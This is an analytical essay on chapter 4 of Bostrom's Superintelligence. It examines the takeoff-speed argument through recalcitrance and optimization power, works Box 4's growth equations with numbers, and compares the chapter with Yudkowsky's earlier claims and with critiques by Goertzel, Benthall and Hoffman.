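Optimization power is design effort weighted by quality, so ten excellent engineers supply more of it than ten mediocre ones. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. He also notes that one could calculate recalcitrance from the effort and the resulting rate of improvement.

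Recalcitrance is therefore whatever number makes the two sides of the formula equal. If 100 researchers raise an AI's score by 5 points in a year, its recalcitrance is 20 researcher-years per point. If 200 researchers raise it by another 5 points the next year, recalcitrance has doubled to 40. The formula works for describing past progress, but predicting future progress requires knowing how recalcitrance will change. Grace listed the formula as the first step of Bostrom's argument and marked it "true by definition". The case for an explosive takeoff has to rest on his claims about optimization power and recalcitrance near human level.

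Recalcitrance can rise as people use up the easy improvements, or fall when one improvement makes others easier. Bostrom illustrates both with a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when only a few pieces are left.

Bostrom expects progress to be difficult on routes to superintelligence that do not involve machines. Better diet does little for people who already eat well, and selecting embryos for intelligence means waiting for the children to grow up. A vast effort to make organisations more efficient yields an improvement of perhaps a couple of per cent a year. Yudkowsky similarly predicted in 1998 that enhancing human brains would lead to a long takeoff.

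Machines may be different, and Bostrom calls it "a very unsafe assumption" that going from human to superhuman level must be harder than reaching human level, just because it starts from a higher point. His clearest case is whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. The first emulation might require scanning machines on an industrial scale. Once it exists, programmers could try to improve it by changing software, for instance by adding neurons to one area of the cortex to see what happens. He expects recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, to fall sharply then. It may rise again later, either because the programmers have found the obvious gains or because the emulations have organised and won limits on copying them.

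With AI proper, he is less sure. He considers three ways in which the algorithms could make for a sudden rise:

- Programmers might lack a single key insight. When somebody finally has it, the AI could leap from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.
- An AI might contain a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and use whichever gives the better answer. The general reasoner could improve for years without any effect on the AI's performance, because its answers were always the worse ones. As soon as it overtook the specialised techniques, the whole AI would start to improve at its pace.
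- People might misjudge the scale. Here Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. We think of the "village idiot" and Einstein as the two ends of the range of intelligence, when on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees they are almost the same point. An AI creeping up this scale would seem merely dumb for a long time, and might then cross the small gap between the two men in a month or so.

He concludes from all this only that the difficulty of improving the algorithms is hard to predict. He is much firmer in the caption to his drawing of the scale, where he writes that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than getting from there to a machine much cleverer than any human. This may be the least hedged forecast in the chapter, but it doesn't imply a fast takeoff. By 2014 people had been working on AI for nearly sixty years without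 reaching the village idiot's level, so the forecast would be correct even if the second step took forty years.

Bostrom argues that even if the algorithms are hard to improve, the AI might improve in other ways, such as by adding to its content, meaning its stored knowledge and skills rather than its core design. TextRunner, a University of Washington program, extracted information from 500 million web pages without really understanding them. Bostrom imagines a distant descendant that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old at something like TextRunner's speed. It thinks faster than an adult but knows much less, so overall it is about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it reads and masters the Library of Congress, making it at least weakly superintelligent. The example works only if the AI reached human level before absorbing all that text. Bostrom states this condition himself,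 and a commenter on Grace's post found it implausible.

The other way is through hardware. More computers can run more copies of a human-level program, and faster computers can run each copy faster. In the short term, twice the money buys about twice the computing power. If the first such program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware, whereas a program that already needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. Custom chips might multiply computing power by another ten to a hundred. New factories and better chip technology would add more, but they normally take several years.

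These are the overhangs from Yudkowsky's 2008 post, arranged in a more orderly way. Bostrom speaks of "the likelihood of a hardware overhang" and says there may also be a content overhang. He thinks an overhang of algorithms, meaning improvements that people have already designed but not yet used, is less likely, though he gives a possible example in a note. Neural networks needed too much computing power to run well when researchers invented them, so researchers set them aside until graphics processors provided enough. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that neural networks now "win contests."

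### Who does the improving

The argument doesn't require low recalcitrance. Bostrom points out that a takeoff could be fast even if the AI became moderately harder to improve, as long as the effort to improve it grew quickly enough. He expects that effort to grow in two phases, unless people deliberately prevent it.

In the first phase, people still do most of the work. Once an AI reaches human level, the project is obviously promising, so its researchers work harder, its owners hire more of them, and investors pay for more computers. This increase in effort and funding could be especially large if a small project took the world by surprise. It doesn't depend on self-improvement, and it is much less prominent in Yudkowsky's account, where the AI mostly improves itself.

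The second phase begins at the crossover. From then on, any gain in the AI's ability also adds to the effort going into its next improvement. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, and Bostrom writes that the doubling time might be "mere seconds in some scenarios" if the improvements are in software. Growth that depends on building factories would be slower.

Grace's reading group pressed on this half of the argument. She set it out in ten steps and gave page numbers for those she could find in the chapter. The others either follow from earlier steps or are premises with no page number. There are three such premises:

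- The ratio of effort to recalcitrance stays high for a while before the crossover.
- A high ratio before the crossover either produces explosive growth by itself or means that the crossover is close.
- Recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.

Grace thought the second of these was the most controversial, and did not think the argument as a whole held. One commenter on her post agreed that people would put more effort into a promising AI, but saw a large gap between that and a project contributing more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. The commenter argued that effort increases in all sorts of fields without any project reaching that point, and wanted to know how much Bostrom expected effort to grow and where he thought the crossover was.

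He gives neither figure, and the argument seems to need both. Ordinary investment might well carry a project to the crossover within a few years if the AI only has to do half of a research team's work. But if it has to match the useful output of the entire semiconductor industry and every university computer science department, a round of hiring will fall far short.

### The verdict

Bostrom closes the chapter with reasons for doubt. Nobody has characterised the recalcitrance curve well in the region that matters. The first human-level AI might come from a large project that already uses expensive supercomputers and could not cheaply add more, and Moore's law might have run out by then. He concludes that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely", but that "the possibility of a slow takeoff cannot be excluded".

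This is milder than the sentence about explosions twelve pages earlier, though the two are compatible if a moderate takeoff counts as explosive. Bostrom uses a third tone in the opening chapter, where he sums up expert opinion by writing that human-level AI "may perhaps fairly soon thereafter" lead to superintelligence. Brundage quotes this passage in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*. A reader could quote the same book to present Bostrom as either cautious or alarmed.

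The verdict also leaves more room for disagreement than Yudkowsky's version did, because it joins two very different outcomes, a fast takeoff and a moderate one, with an "or". Suppose Carla gives a fast takeoff a 5 per cent chance, a moderate one 75 per cent and a slow one 20 per cent, while Dev gives them 65, 30 and 5. Both can accept Bostrom's conclusion, even though Carla thinks it quite unlikely that humanity could lose control of its future over a weekend and Dev thinks this is the main thing to worry about.

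Bostrom's conclusion, "more likely", is also stronger than his premises. He says that recalcitrance could be low in "some possible circumstances", that there may be a content overhang, and that growing effort would create "a real possibility" of a fast or moderate takeoff even if recalcitrance didn't fall. He does call it likely that extra hardware would easily make a human-level program faster or more numerous, and that optimization power will increase. But he also writes that it is unclear how hard the extra hardware would be to get, and that effort could increase by any amount. A long list of possible routes to a fast takeoff does raise its probability, but how much depends on how probable each route is and how many possible obstacles belong on a similar list.

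Bostrom is less open to the possibility of failure than Yudkowsky had become. All three of his takeoff classes end in strong superintelligence. He mentions that there might be no takeoff only in the chapter's last note, where he writes that preventing one would probably take some "defeater", such as an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky had long allowed that self-improvement might fizzle. The two positions are compatible, because people could go on improving an AI whose self-improvement had fizzled, and the result would be a slow takeoff. But someone who read only chapter 4 might not realise that the feedback loop can fail.

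### What changed, claim by claim

The table sets the main claims of chapter 4 beside Yudkowsky's earlier ones.

| Claim | Yudkowsky | *Superintelligence*, chapter 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | Self-improvement peters out or goes "FOOM"; a gradual rise needs "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" (2008) | Three speeds, from minutes to centuries, none of them excluded | Softened |
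| Chance of a very fast takeoff | "Ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely scenario (2001) | Fast or moderate more likely than slow; fast and moderate not ranked | Softened |
| When self-improvement takes over | When an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do (2008) | At a crossover, perhaps gradually and task by task | Softened |
| General character of the takeoff | A feedback loop that "would shoot upward" | "It will likely be explosive" | Kept in substance |
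| The human range | Village idiot and Einstein almost the same point (2008) | The same scale, quoted from Yudkowsky | Kept |
| Overhangs | Computers to take over or rent, fast processors, underused data (2008) | Hardware and content, with algorithms less likely | Kept |
| Growth equation | Income reinvested in bonds (2008) | The same equation, for constant recalcitrance | Kept |
| The central unknown | Returns on cognitive reinvestment (2013) | Recalcitrance | Kept, renamed |
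| Chain reaction in uranium | A model for self-sustaining improvement (2008, 2013) | Absent | Dropped |
| Evolution of the human brain | Evidence that brains did not get much harder to improve (2013) | Absent | Dropped |
| Historical precedent | A poor guide to AI (2008) | A base rate of zero, conceded and then outweighed | Added |

Bostrom credits Yudkowsky for several of the claims in the "kept" rows. He quotes the village idiot passage under Yudkowsky's name and refers readers to the 2013 report for a more recent discussion. In a note to the worked case with constant recalcitrance, he says that Yudkowsky discussed a similar example in 2008. He does not cite the 1996 doubling series, although his second worked case, in which growth would reach infinity in a finite time, has the same general form.

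Most of the softening is in the first two rows. Bostrom never makes Yudkowsky's argument that a gradual rise would need a suspiciously exact balance. He treats a slow takeoff as an ordinary but less likely possibility, so evidence of ordinary diminishing returns would weaken his view by degrees, whereas it would directly undermine Yudkowsky's.

When Bostrom replaced Yudkowsky's chain reaction with the crossover, he changed the substance as well as the imagery. In the uranium pile, everything depends on k, the number of further improvements that each one sets off. The crossover is only the point where the AI's own work becomes the main driver of its progress. An AI that did all of its own research would be past the crossover even if each gain were half the size of the last and its progress were about to stall. Bostrom allows for this when he says only that explosive growth follows the crossover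 "under a fairly wide range of different shapes of the recalcitrance curve". Still, the word "crossover" suggests, as Yudkowsky's k did not, that the explosion starts when the AI takes charge.

### What Bostrom thought before the book

Bostrom had been writing about takeoff speed almost as long as Yudkowsky had, so Superintelligence was not simply a milder version of Yudkowsky's claim. Bostrom's 1998 paper includes a section headed "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence", which describes a "positive feedback loop" in which AIs help to build better AIs. He expected funding to increase once AI reached human level, which is also the first phase of the 2014 argument. He also pointed out that an AI could copy another's skills without repeating the training.

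He argued that the prediction would hold even without the loop. If nobody improved the software, computers would still keep getting faster, and after a few doublings of eighteen months each, a human-level AI would be a "weak superintelligence", with the abilities of a human brain at a much higher speed. Three doublings take four and a half years and make the AI eight times as fast. Superintelligence would class that pace as moderate at best, but it is a minimum because it leaves out every other source of improvement.

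Two years later he was more doubtful about the timing. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which the journal *Futures* published in 2003, Bostrom (2000) again expected human-level AI to lead "quickly" to something greater. He predicted this step "with great confidence" but called its time-scale "somewhat uncertain". In his example, machine speed doubled every two years, so fourteen years after reaching human level, machines could think more than a hundred times as fast as people. He added that better software would probably make the real pace quicker.

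In that paper, Bostrom wrote that "some authors have speculated" about the feedback loop, citing Vinge. He added that returns might instead diminish once researchers had made the easiest improvements, and concluded that there was "no clear way of predicting which way it will go". In 2014 he thought he could predict it well enough to call a slow takeoff improbable.

In the abstract of another early paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would bring "explosive progress" in science and technology. He was describing what would happen after a superintelligence existed, though the phrase is easy to misread as a claim about how long it would take to get one.

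By 2009 Bostrom's language had moved towards Yudkowsky's. In his answer to that year's question from the website Edge, "What will change everything?", he described a "seed AI" that makes smarter versions of itself in ever faster cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours". He presented this as one type of scenario and said the transition might instead be "more gradual and multi-polar". More generally, he claimed that the step from human level to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker" than the step from 2009 to human level. He also thought human level might be centuries away, so a takeoff of several decades could have been consistent with that claim.

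*Superintelligence* states the hard takeoff claims more cautiously than Yudkowsky did, but more firmly than Bostrom's own 2000 paper. Bostrom may not have got the feedback loop from Yudkowsky, since it was in his work by 1998 and he could have taken it from Vinge or Good. In both early papers he thanks Robin Hanson, who had objected to Yudkowsky's doubling series in 1996. "Seed AI" and the village-idiot scale are better evidence of a debt to Yudkowsky, because they are particular to him and Bostrom took them up later.

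### How reviewers read the hedges

Goertzel, an AI developer who knew both men, titled one section of his review "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He wrote that nearly all of the book's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's work earlier or at the same time, often in a plainer and more extreme form. He saw Bostrom's contribution as presenting them with the detail and force of a first-rate analytic philosopher. This is mostly right for takeoff speed, as the table suggests, but Goertzel gives Yudkowsky sole credit for some ideas that were widely shared by the late 1990s.

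Goertzel's other, more serious charge was that Bostrom took care never to write anything that events could definitely prove wrong, while leaving no doubt about what he believed, and that he moved from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. Goertzel aimed this mainly at the claim that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. He largely agreed with Bostrom about speed, and read him as expecting a gap of years rather than decades between human-level and radically superhuman AI. Goertzel expected the gap to be well under the sixteen years that Ray Kurzweil had predicted. But the charge also fits chapter 4, where Bostrom uses a series of things that could happen to support a conclusion about what is likely.

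As one example of slanted writing, Goertzel quoted Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, including the words "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost." The book has "Nobody *need* even notice". By leaving out the hedge, Goertzel turned something that might happen into something that does, which weakens his example. His main complaint about the passage still holds, since Bostrom assumes there that a fast takeoff is a game people can lose and doesn't mention that it might go well.

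Other readers differed on how likely Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was. *Book review* (2014), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, called the discussion of takeoff "disappointingly philosophical". The reviewer thought that Bostrom gave a "vague but implausibly high probability" to an AI outgrowing all of humanity within days, and had made little attempt to check this against how software and intelligence have improved in the past. Brundage read the book as making a much weaker claim, that people should take a fast or moderate takeoff seriously. Brundage found it "highly tentative and caveated", thought this appropriate for such a young field, and judged that it "hardly settles the issue" of whether one project could quickly leave the rest of the world behind.

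The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, also thought Bostrom was careful about likelihoods. Thorn summarised chapter 4 without giving its verdict, and took from it the advice that, other things being equal, we should pursue AI in a way that tends to make the takeoff slow. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the intelligence explosion as "a serious possibility". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a "speculative event" in which an AI learns to improve itself and pulls ahead "in short order".

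These readings range from a serious possibility to an implausibly high chance of a takeoff lasting days, and the text doesn't show which is closest to what Bostrom believed. It does rule out some views, since he could not honestly have written the chapter if he had given a slow takeoff a 90 per cent chance. Within those limits, his hedges may reflect real doubt, academic habit, or a wish to persuade readers put off by Yudkowsky's manner.

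Goertzel thought readers could tell what Bostrom believed despite his hedges, but Bostrom's 1998 paper shows how they can get this wrong. The paper argued at length for what its abstract called "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In a postscript ten years later, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there was a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 per cent. Anyone who had inferred his credence from the argument would probably have put it too high, and readers who find a confident belief in overnight takeoff behind the wording of chapter 4 may be making the same mistake.

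## The equation worked through with numbers

Bostrom's chapter leaves the speed of takeoff open, but a boxed passage in it, Box 4, works through two examples in months. The box puts the formula in the notation of calculus:

dI/dt = O ÷ R

I is the AI's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Bostrom divides O into the AI's own effort, the effort of the project building it, and any work by the rest of the world that helps improve that system. The last part can be small, because most of the world's researchers are working on something else. Occasionally one project has more of the relevant talent than everyone outside it, as the Manhattan Project did when it brought a large share of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. The AI reaches the crossover when its own effort exceeds the other two parts combined.

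### Bostrom's two examples

The simpler example keeps recalcitrance constant, at a value k. Bostrom assumes that the AI does all the work and puts its whole intelligence into improving itself, so O = I. Then

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = Ae^(t/k)

where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69k. If k is a year, the AI's intelligence doubles every eight months or so, and if k is a minute, it doubles every 42 seconds. Nothing in the equation favours one value over the other.

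In the other example, recalcitrance falls. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c, and the AI's ability doubles every 18 months. Steady doubling means that the same effort buys larger and larger gains, first from 1 to 2, then from 2 to 4. An AI that is twice as able must therefore be half as hard to improve by one more unit, so R = 1/I. Bostrom then assumes that this pattern continues while the AI adds its own effort to that of the people:

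dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ (1/I) = (c + I)I

At the crossover, I equals c. Let x be the AI's ability as a multiple of its level at that moment. An 18-month doubling time makes c about 0.0385 a month, and integrating the equation gives the time since the crossover:

t = 18 × log₂(2x ÷ (x + 1)) months

For a doubling, x is 2, the fraction is 4/3, and the time is 7.5 months. A thousandfold gain takes 17.97 months. Bostrom writes 17.9, which is slightly too early because the gain by then is only about 260-fold. The fraction stays below 2 however large x becomes, so the time stays below 18 months, and at 18 months the equation gives infinite intelligence. Bostrom notes that physical limits would take effect first.

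Most of the AI's growth comes just before the equation diverges. A month before that point, the AI is only about 25 times as capable as it was at the crossover.

This is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's classification. The 18 months start at the crossover, which comes after the AI has reached human level, so the whole takeoff would last longer than that. Bostrom calls takeoff "likely" to be "explosive" in this chapter, but even on its most explosive curve, people would have more than a year to notice the takeoff.

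In this model, the time from crossover to infinity always equals the doubling time that people were achieving on their own. A three-day takeoff would therefore require people to be doubling the AI's ability every three days already. A steeper fall in recalcitrance shortens the takeoff less than one might expect. With the same starting pace and R = 1/I², ability reaches infinity after eight months. With R = 1/I¹⁰, where each doubling of ability makes the next unit about a thousand times easier to gain, it still takes six weeks. A fast takeoff needs either a much quicker starting pace or a sudden jump. Bostrom allows for both elsewhere in the chapter, but Box 4 includes neither.

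### An older curve

The falling-recalcitrance example is close to the halving series that Yudkowsky published in 1996. In that series, AIs double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. If they run at s times their original speed, they get through s years of work in each calendar year, so

ds/dt = 0.35s²

Multiplied out, Box 4's equation is dI/dt = I² + cI. The cI term is the outside help, which matters less as the AI grows. This curve and the smooth version of Yudkowsky's 1996 series are both hyperbolic, meaning they reach infinity in a finite time. The smooth 1996 curve does so in 2.9 years. Yudkowsky's figure is four years because his series has the speed jump at the end of each doubling instead of rising continuously.

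The argument predates Yudkowsky's work. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985. Chalmers calls it a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster or cleverer without becoming both.

The curve appears again in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where Yudkowsky imagines that chip designers are software running on the chips they design. He writes dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time the designers have experienced and e^y is the speed of their chips. The speed is then 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. Bostrom cites the post beside his constant-recalcitrance example, but this passage is much closer to his other example.

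Yudkowsky called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic". He also noted that a research bottleneck would still take the designers the same amount of their own time. If the designers were running at 64 times human speed and chip progress stalled for ten years of their research, the stall would last 57 calendar days. This assumes their laboratory equipment has sped up as much as they have, which is roughly what Hanson had disputed in 1996.

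### Changing only the recalcitrance

Bostrom's two examples differ in more than their recalcitrance. The falling-recalcitrance example includes outside help and a doubling time taken from history, and the constant one has neither. To see what recalcitrance does by itself, suppose that three AIs reach the crossover with the same ability, which we can call 1. People supply an effort of 1 to each AI and go on supplying it. All three start at the same pace, the one in Box 4, and differ only in how R changes as they improve. With c still at 0.0385 a month, the equations and their solutions are:

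- If R = 1/I, then dI/dt = c(I + 1)I, and t = 18 × log₂(2I ÷ (I + 1)) months.
- If R = 1, then dI/dt = c(I + 1), and t = 18 × log₂((I + 1) ÷ 2) months.
- If R = I, then dI/dt = c(I + 1) ÷ I, and t = 26 × (I − 1 − ln((I + 1) ÷ 2)) months.

With constant recalcitrance, a thousandfold gain takes 18 months times the logarithm, 8.97, which is 161 months, or a little over 13 years. With R = I, the bracketed term is 993, and the same gain takes nearly 26,000 months.

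| Gain since the crossover | R = 1/I | R constant | R = I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | 18 months | 13 years | 2,100 years |

The thousandfold gain takes about 1,400 times as long in the right-hand column as in the left, although the AI is past the crossover in both.

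The first doubling takes between 7.5 and 15 months in all three columns. Someone watching a real AI at that stage, with noisy measurements and a changing research budget, could easily mistake one curve for another.

Bostrom says the examples are only illustrations, and he uses them to claim only that the feedback loop strongly tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. The claim holds in every column. If people did all the work, the thousandfold gain would take 15 years with R = 1/I, about 2,160 years with constant R, and more than a million years with R = I. With R = I, the AI's own work makes the gain about 500 times faster, but it still takes 2,100 years.

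Recalcitrance also determines how much time an overhang saves. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace objected that the hardware and content overhangs had probably been used up already and were one-off events anyway, so the argument for fast growth had to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. Suppose an overhang remains and makes the AI ten times as able on the day of the crossover. If R = 1/I, the thousandfold gain now takes ten weeks instead of 18 months. If R = I, the overhang saves 16 years out of 2,100. A one-off gain can therefore cause a fast takeoff, but only if the AI was already going to be easy to improve.

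### Where the falling recalcitrance comes from

Bostrom got R = 1/I by assuming that a constant effort had been doubling the AI's ability every 18 months, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. If the effort also doubled every 18 months, then each unit of ability took as much effort as the one before, recalcitrance was constant, and the thousandfold gain takes 13 years. If the effort doubled every three years, R was 1/√I, and the equation diverges after 41 months. These forecasts differ only because they are based on different assumptions about how many people and how much money it took to double ability in the past.

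Bostrom concedes in a note that investment in chip factories and the industry's workforce have both grown, so Moore's law alone did not give such rapid growth per unit of input. He suggests that an 18-month doubling is "more historically plausible" if one includes advances in software. He cites a history of computing costs for Moore's law, but no figure for the software advances.

Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, is more doubtful, calling the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous. He argues that Moore's law is what one would expect from Wright's law, under which costs fall as an industry's total output accumulates. Costs then fall exponentially only because output rises exponentially. He cites a 2013 study of industries with exponentially falling costs, which found that production doubled in less time than costs took to halve. On that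 reading, much of the progress in computing came from people putting more into it.

### Whether a gradual rise needs a coincidence

One can test Yudkowsky's 2008 claim, that only a coincidence would keep a self-improving AI from either petering out or going FOOM, by looking at the growth curves that lie in between. Hoffman generalises Box 4 by leaving out the outside help and letting growth depend on any power of the AI's intelligence. In its simplest form, the equation is

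dI/dt = I^a

The exponent a measures how strongly a gain in ability feeds into the next gain. With O = I, it corresponds to a recalcitrance of I^(1−a), so recalcitrance rises with ability if a is below 1 and falls if a is above 1. Starting from I = 1, the solution for any a other than 1 is

I = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1−a))

Each AI in the table below starts at a pace that would double its ability in the first year if the pace never changed.

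| Exponent a | Recalcitrance as ability rises | Form of growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises in proportion | Straight line | 999 years |
| 0.5 | Rises as the square root | Polynomial, speeding up | 61 years |
| 0.9 | Rises slightly | Polynomial, speeding up | 10 years |
| 1 | Constant | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| 1.1 | Falls slightly | Infinite after 10 years | 5 years |
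| 2 | Falls in proportion | Infinite after 1 year | 1 year |

If a is 0.5, the AI is 4 times as able after two years as it was at the start, 9 times after four and 16 times after six. Its growth slows in percentage terms, but each year's gain is larger than the last. Growth neither levels off nor goes FOOM, and any exponent between 0 and 1 gives a curve of this general kind.

Yudkowsky was right that exactly exponential growth would take a coincidence, because a has to be 1 and not 0.99 or 1.01. But a rise can be gradual without being exponential, and crossing a = 1 makes no dramatic difference over the range that matters here. A thousandfold gain takes ten years at a = 0.9, seven at a = 1 and five at a = 1.1. The curve for a = 1.1 eventually reaches infinity and the other two never do, but physical limits would stop all three before that.

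The equation leaves Yudkowsky a partial defence. If the starting pace is a thousand times higher, the ten-year takeoff with an exponent of 0.9 takes less than four days, so he could apply his keyhole argument to the starting pace instead. The algebra neither supports nor undermines this use of the argument, because the starting pace is an input.

Yudkowsky came close to accepting the point about exponents in a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he told Hanson that closing the loop "doesn't necessarily hockey-stick". He added that a process with sublinear returns would become slower once it fed on itself, but in simple cases it becomes faster. If output grows as √t without feedback, the same function with feedback gives roughly t²/4. The curve then bends gently upwards instead of levelling off, which is the sort of middle path he had called unlikely three days before he published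 the post.

### Benthall's objection

Rising recalcitrance is the basis of the best-known formal criticism of Box 4. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets both halves of the formula increase in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (pI + q) ÷ (rI + s)

Here p, q, r and s are positive constants. As I becomes large, q and s become negligible and the rate of growth approaches p/r. The mathematics is correct, and it implies that the AI then improves at a steady pace forever, as in the R = I column above, with no explosion.

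Benthall also wrongly claims that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility" that recalcitrance might increase with intelligence. Immediately after introducing the formula, Bostrom says that the easiest improvements often come first, "leading to diminishing returns (increasing recalcitrance)" as the low-hanging fruit runs out. Benthall uses the same image to explain what he thinks Bostrom missed. Bostrom returns to rising recalcitrance several times in the chapter but never works out an example. Box 4 contains one case with constant recalcitrance, one with falling recalcitrance, and a remark that other shapes are possible.

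Benthall then tries to show that recalcitrance really would be high, at least for prediction, which he takes to be an essential part of intelligence. He models the AI as a reasoner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Such a reasoner can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
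- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better priors, though Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way to choose these without data.
- It can get more informative data, which requires dealing with the outside world.

He concludes that an AI can't improve its predictions much by rewriting itself, and that people worried about AI should think about data access and storage instead.

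The limits are real, but we can infer little about takeoff from them, because recalcitrance can be infinite at a limit and low all the way up to it. No runner can finish a race in less than zero seconds, but a slow runner may still find it easy to cut a minute. Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for most interesting problems, so a human-level AI might have enormous room to improve in accuracy and speed. Benthall doesn't estimate how much. He also allows that the AI might acquire better hardware and data, two of the routes Bostrom emphasises.

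A commenter on the LessWrong post about Benthall's paper, also called *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied that high recalcitrance was not enough for Benthall's conclusion. Recalcitrance would have to increase at least in proportion to intelligence over the range of interest, and the commenter said Benthall had given little support for that. The table of exponents confirms the need for a proportional increase if an explosion means growth that keeps speeding up. If it means growth that is at least exponential, a much gentler rise in recalcitrance will prevent it, but the difference may be small in practice. With an exponent of 0.9, growth is slower than exponential, but the AI still becomes a thousand times as able in ten years.

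### An AI that can also trade

In Box 4 the AI puts all of its intelligence into improving itself. Hoffman asks whether it would do better to spend some of its time earning money. His AI has two inputs, software (S), which it has to write itself, and hardware (H), which it can buy. Its ability depends on S^α × H^β, where α and β measure how much each input matters. At every moment it divides its effort between writing software and working for pay.

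The best share of effort for the AI to spend on its own software turns out to be

α ÷ (α + β)

If the two inputs matter equally, the AI should spend half its time on self-improvement and half earning money to buy computers. If hardware matters three times as much, it should spend only a quarter on self-improvement. Hoffman shows that this share stays the same if wages rise exponentially or hardware gets steadily cheaper. Borrowing can change the share, because money buys computers but not private algorithms. In the equal case, once the project borrows more than the AI's own work is worth, the AI should stop earning money and spend all its time improving its software.

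This bears on Hanson's objection that an AI would gain more from the wider economy than from working on itself. In Hoffman's model the AI does both, and progress in the economy contributes to its growth. A project's chance of pulling far ahead then depends largely on whether it keeps its software secret. If projects license their algorithms to one another, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading AI, and a single winner is unlikely however quickly they all improve.

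The sum α + β doesn't determine the type of growth by itself. Hoffman states that growth is polynomial if the sum is below 1, exponential if it equals 1, and infinite in a finite time if it is above 1. That is correct if intelligence equals the product of the two inputs, but he starts with a version in which intelligence is the *logarithm* of the product and α and β are both 1. Their sum is 2, yet intelligence in that version grows more and more slowly and never comes near a singularity. The scale used for intelligence therefore changes the shape of the takeoff, though the best division of effort is the same on either scale.

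### The missing units

Box 4 has the same difficulty, since Bostrom gives no scale for intelligence. Suppose that 100 researchers work on an AI for two years, and that its score on a test rises from 80 per cent to 90 per cent in the first year and to 95 per cent in the second. Measured in percentage points, the AI gained 10 and then 5, so its recalcitrance doubled from 10 to 20 researcher-years per point. Measured in right answers per wrong answer, its score rose from 4 to 9 to 19, a gain of 5 and then 10, so its recalcitrance halved from 20 to 10 researcher-years per unit. The choice of scale therefore determines whether recalcitrance rises or falls, and the table of takeoff speeds depends on which it does.

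Changing the measure of intelligence can change the shape of the growth curve as much as one likes. In the pure hyperbolic case, where dI/dt = I², intelligence becomes infinite in finite time, but 1 − 1/I rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the same period.

Chalmers acknowledges that he assumes a measure that assigns every system a value for intelligence, and that someone might deny such a measure exists. The speed explosion avoids this problem because a chip that does twice as many operations per second is twice as fast by any measure. This is probably part of why Bostrom describes the result of his thousandfold gain as "speed superintelligence".

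In Box 4, Bostrom fixes the scale without much comment by setting the AI's effort equal to I, which measures its intelligence by the amount of design work it can do. Hoffman states this assumption outright, and Bostrom says in a note that the ability that matters most here is the AI's skill at improving itself. One could then measure I in researchers, so that an AI has an intelligence of 50 if replacing it would take 50 people of a given quality. On this scale, percentage points and ratios of right answers are irrelevant, and a thousandfold gain means a thousand times as much useful research.

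This scale makes recalcitrance measurable in principle, but only after the fact. It works badly for an AI that can do things no number of people could do. It is clearest below and around human level, and stops being useful at about the point where the forecasts in the tables begin to diverge.

In the equation, the difference between a takeoff of 18 months and one of 2,100 years comes from how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves. Bostrom's cautious wording reflects real ignorance about that, while Yudkowsky's dichotomy required knowledge of it that he didn't have. The equation can't show which column of the table describes the world. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* deals with this by putting probabilities on the inputs instead of choosing one curve, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate.

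## What each takeoff speed implies for strategy

People who don't know how recalcitrance will change still have to decide what to do about AI. Bostrom's three classes of takeoff give them a rough guide. They would rely on advance preparations in a fast takeoff, on existing institutions in a moderate one, and on solutions found along the way in a slow one.

The guide is easy to follow for a reader who knows how fast the takeoff will be. Bostrom did not claim to know, so readers have to ask which recommendations are still good when the speed is uncertain.

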